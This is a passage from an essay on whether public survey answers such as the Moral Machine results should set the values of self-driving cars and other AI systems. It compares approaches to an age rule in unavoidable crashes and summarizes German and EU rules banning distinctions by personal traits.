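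Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley dilemmas against four objections, including that they won't happen and that they address the wrong question. Bonnefon and colleagues treat the dilemmas as a model of the small shifts in risk that add up over many ordinary journeys, so their defence doesn't depend on trolley-style crashes happening.

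They imagine one model of car that kills two pedestrians for every passenger, and another that kills seven. Regulators faced a similar problem with bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of large vehicles, and many banned them because they disproportionately harmed people outside the vehicle.

This reply is convincing about passengers and pedestrians. Anthony and De Freitas concede part of it when they say that cars may learn to give pedestrians priority over stationary objects such as parked cars. But the reply is much less convincing for questions about executives and homeless people, because a car can't tell them apart.

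Surveys would also need to show respondents both the ratio of pedestrian to passenger deaths and the totals. Suppose that, over the same distance, one car model kills 100 passengers and 200 pedestrians, and a second kills 20 passengers and 140 pedestrians. The second has the worse ratio, at seven to one rather than two to one, but it is safer for both passengers and pedestrians. A picture of one fatal crash shows neither the ratio nor the totals.

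### Trade-offs that people can see

With other AI systems, value choices can be studied without imagining a crash. Bonnefon and colleagues describe two American programmes that used points to set priorities when matching kidney patients with donors. Before a 2016 update, one gave a 17-year-old patient 2 points for age, and gave 3 points to a patient at the donor's transplant centre. The other gave 100 points for being 17 and 25 for being at the same centre.

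The first programme valued a shared centre slightly more than youth, and the second valued youth four times as much. Members of the public can compare these weightings and say which they prefer. Their answers would be about the system's actual rules, so researchers would have to guess much less than with the Moral Machine.

Sentencing algorithms are at the other extreme. If black and white defendants have different rearrest rates, a risk score can't both mean the same thing for each group and make the same kinds of mistakes about each at the same rates. The choice between the two matters a great deal to defendants, but Bonnefon and colleagues admit that they don't know how to turn it into a one-sentence dilemma. Until somebody does, survey answers may mostly reflect whether people understood the question.

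### Filtering the answers first

Savulescu and colleagues want to take public answers into account without being bound by them. Their procedure adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together.

The first step is to screen the data. Policymakers check whether participants understood the question and had time to think, whether irrelevant wording changed their answers, and whether the sample represents the population. They discard answers that clearly come from prejudice.

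In the second step, policymakers compare the remaining preferences with established ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues use three. Kantians hold that everyone has equal dignity, so nobody may trade one person's rights for another's benefit. Utilitarians want the greatest total wellbeing. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. Policymakers have strong reason to follow a preference that fits several theories, and should give no weight to one that fits none, however popular it is.

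Applied to the Moral Machine, the procedure rules out sparing women over men because none of the three theories supports it. It allows saving more lives because utilitarians and contractualists both accept that. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, but in a survey about intensive care, 107 of 109 participants chose to save the five.

Answers about disability show why the filter matters. In the same survey, people prioritized non-disabled infants even when the other infant's disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues don't turn this preference into a rule, because many disabled people report being highly satisfied with their lives, and the public may be wrong about how much a disability reduces wellbeing.

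The procedure is a clear improvement on averaging, because policymakers have to say why they accepted one preference and rejected another. But the paper proposing it screens the Moral Machine results leniently. It takes the similar answers to text and pictures as a sign that framing mattered little, although Bigman and Gray had already shown that adding an equal-treatment option changes most of the results. The paper also admits to having no method for cases in which the public and some theories disagree with other theories, so two careful committees could follow the same steps and write different rules.

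### A girl of ten and a man of eighty

Suppose a car's brakes fail and it will hit either a ten-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old man. The table shows how each approach would handle the man's age.

| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Follow the Moral Machine's average answer | The car spares the girl |
| Follow the most common answer when a survey offers equal treatment | The car ignores age |
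| Harris | Popularity doesn't count, so an age rule needs a moral justification |
| Jaques | The car ignores age and perhaps chooses at random, after the city has done what it can to prevent the crash |
| Anthony and De Freitas | The car tries to avoid both and has no age rule |
| Savulescu and colleagues | The car may spare the girl, because the age gap is large |

The survey's two measures of public opinion gave different results, so even a government that wanted to follow the survey would have to choose which one to use.

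Jaques asks readers to picture a supermarket car park where cars follow a rule to spare the younger person. Children run about safely while the cars swerve around them, and older people are almost certain to get run over. The example is exaggerated, because cars in a car park move slowly and can nearly always stop. But an age rule would still shift deaths onto older people, an effect that somebody judging a single crash doesn't see. If 100 crashes a year each forced a choice between one young and one old person, choosing at random would kill about 50 of each, while an age rule would kill 100 old people.

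An age rule is still easier to defend than a rule about sex, because people who live long enough belong to both age groups. Someone who didn't know how old they would be might accept more risk at eighty in return for less at ten. But this would be unfair to people who are already eighty when the cars are introduced, since they would face the higher risk without having had the lower risk as children.

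Savulescu and colleagues would favour the younger person only when the age gap is large. They suggest saving a ten-year-old over an eighty-year-old, but tossing a coin between a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old. Somebody would then have to decide how large the gap must be, and the car would have to estimate ages accurately enough to apply that threshold.

### What governments decided

Germany's ethics commission rejected any age rule in 2017, the year before the Moral Machine results came out. Its ninth rule bans distinctions by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents. Savulescu and colleagues see Kantian thinking behind the ban, though the commission didn't require cars to give everyone an equal chance by lottery.

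A European Commission expert group chaired by Bonnefon reported in 2020 that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can count as ethical if it follows from how the car distributes risk all the time, with the aim of safer roads and equality between kinds of road user. The group didn't tell manufacturers whom a car should hit. Its position is close to Bonnefon's own argument about everyday driving, and it gives no role to the public's preference for the young.

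Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires accident-avoidance systems to put human life first and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain the same ban and also forbid a vehicle to put its occupants' lives above those of people outside it.

These rules are consistent with the public's preference for putting people before animals or property. They conflict with the forced-choice answers about age, sex, fitness and status, but fit the answers of most of Bigman and Gray's participants, who chose equal treatment when it was an option.

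### Forecasting anger and setting values

Much of this dispute mixes up two uses of vignette answers that need different evidence. A company or government may use the answers to predict how people will react to a machine, or as the public's authorization for the values it builds in.

To forecast public reactions, researchers need to ask the people whose reactions matter, such as likely buyers or voters in the city where the self-driving cars will run. They should describe each case the way these people would hear about a real one, usually through a news report about one victim. Above all, they need to compare earlier answers with later reactions. So far, hypothetical choices have predicted real ones only weakly, and hardly anyone has tested whether they predict anger at a machine.

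Anyone using vignette answers to forecast public reaction should also keep the prejudiced ones. If the public would be angrier about the death of an executive than the death of a homeless man, a company that wants to anticipate complaints needs to know that, although it should never program a car to act on that preference. The screening that Savulescu and colleagues recommend would make such a forecast less accurate.

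They also advise giving more weight to what people do than to what they say. They note that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in one survey said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. Part of that gap may come from who gets a diagnosis, since women who would continue the pregnancy have less reason to seek one. Past behaviour is better for predicting what people will do, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to their values. People who approve of cars that save the most lives and then buy one that protects its own passengers haven't shown that their first answer was mistaken.

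Public answers need more than accurate measurement to have authority over the values AI systems are given. The participants should represent everyone the system affects, including people who will never use it. They need the relevant facts, time to hear objections, and the option to choose equal treatment or reject the question. They should also answer more than once, because about one in seven people reverse their verdict on a typical dilemma within a week. Then a body that voters can remove has to make the decision, within limits that protect minorities.

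A citizens' jury, in which a small cross-section of the public studies an issue before giving advice, comes much closer to this than a website does. Savulescu and colleagues include such juries in their procedure, alongside large surveys.
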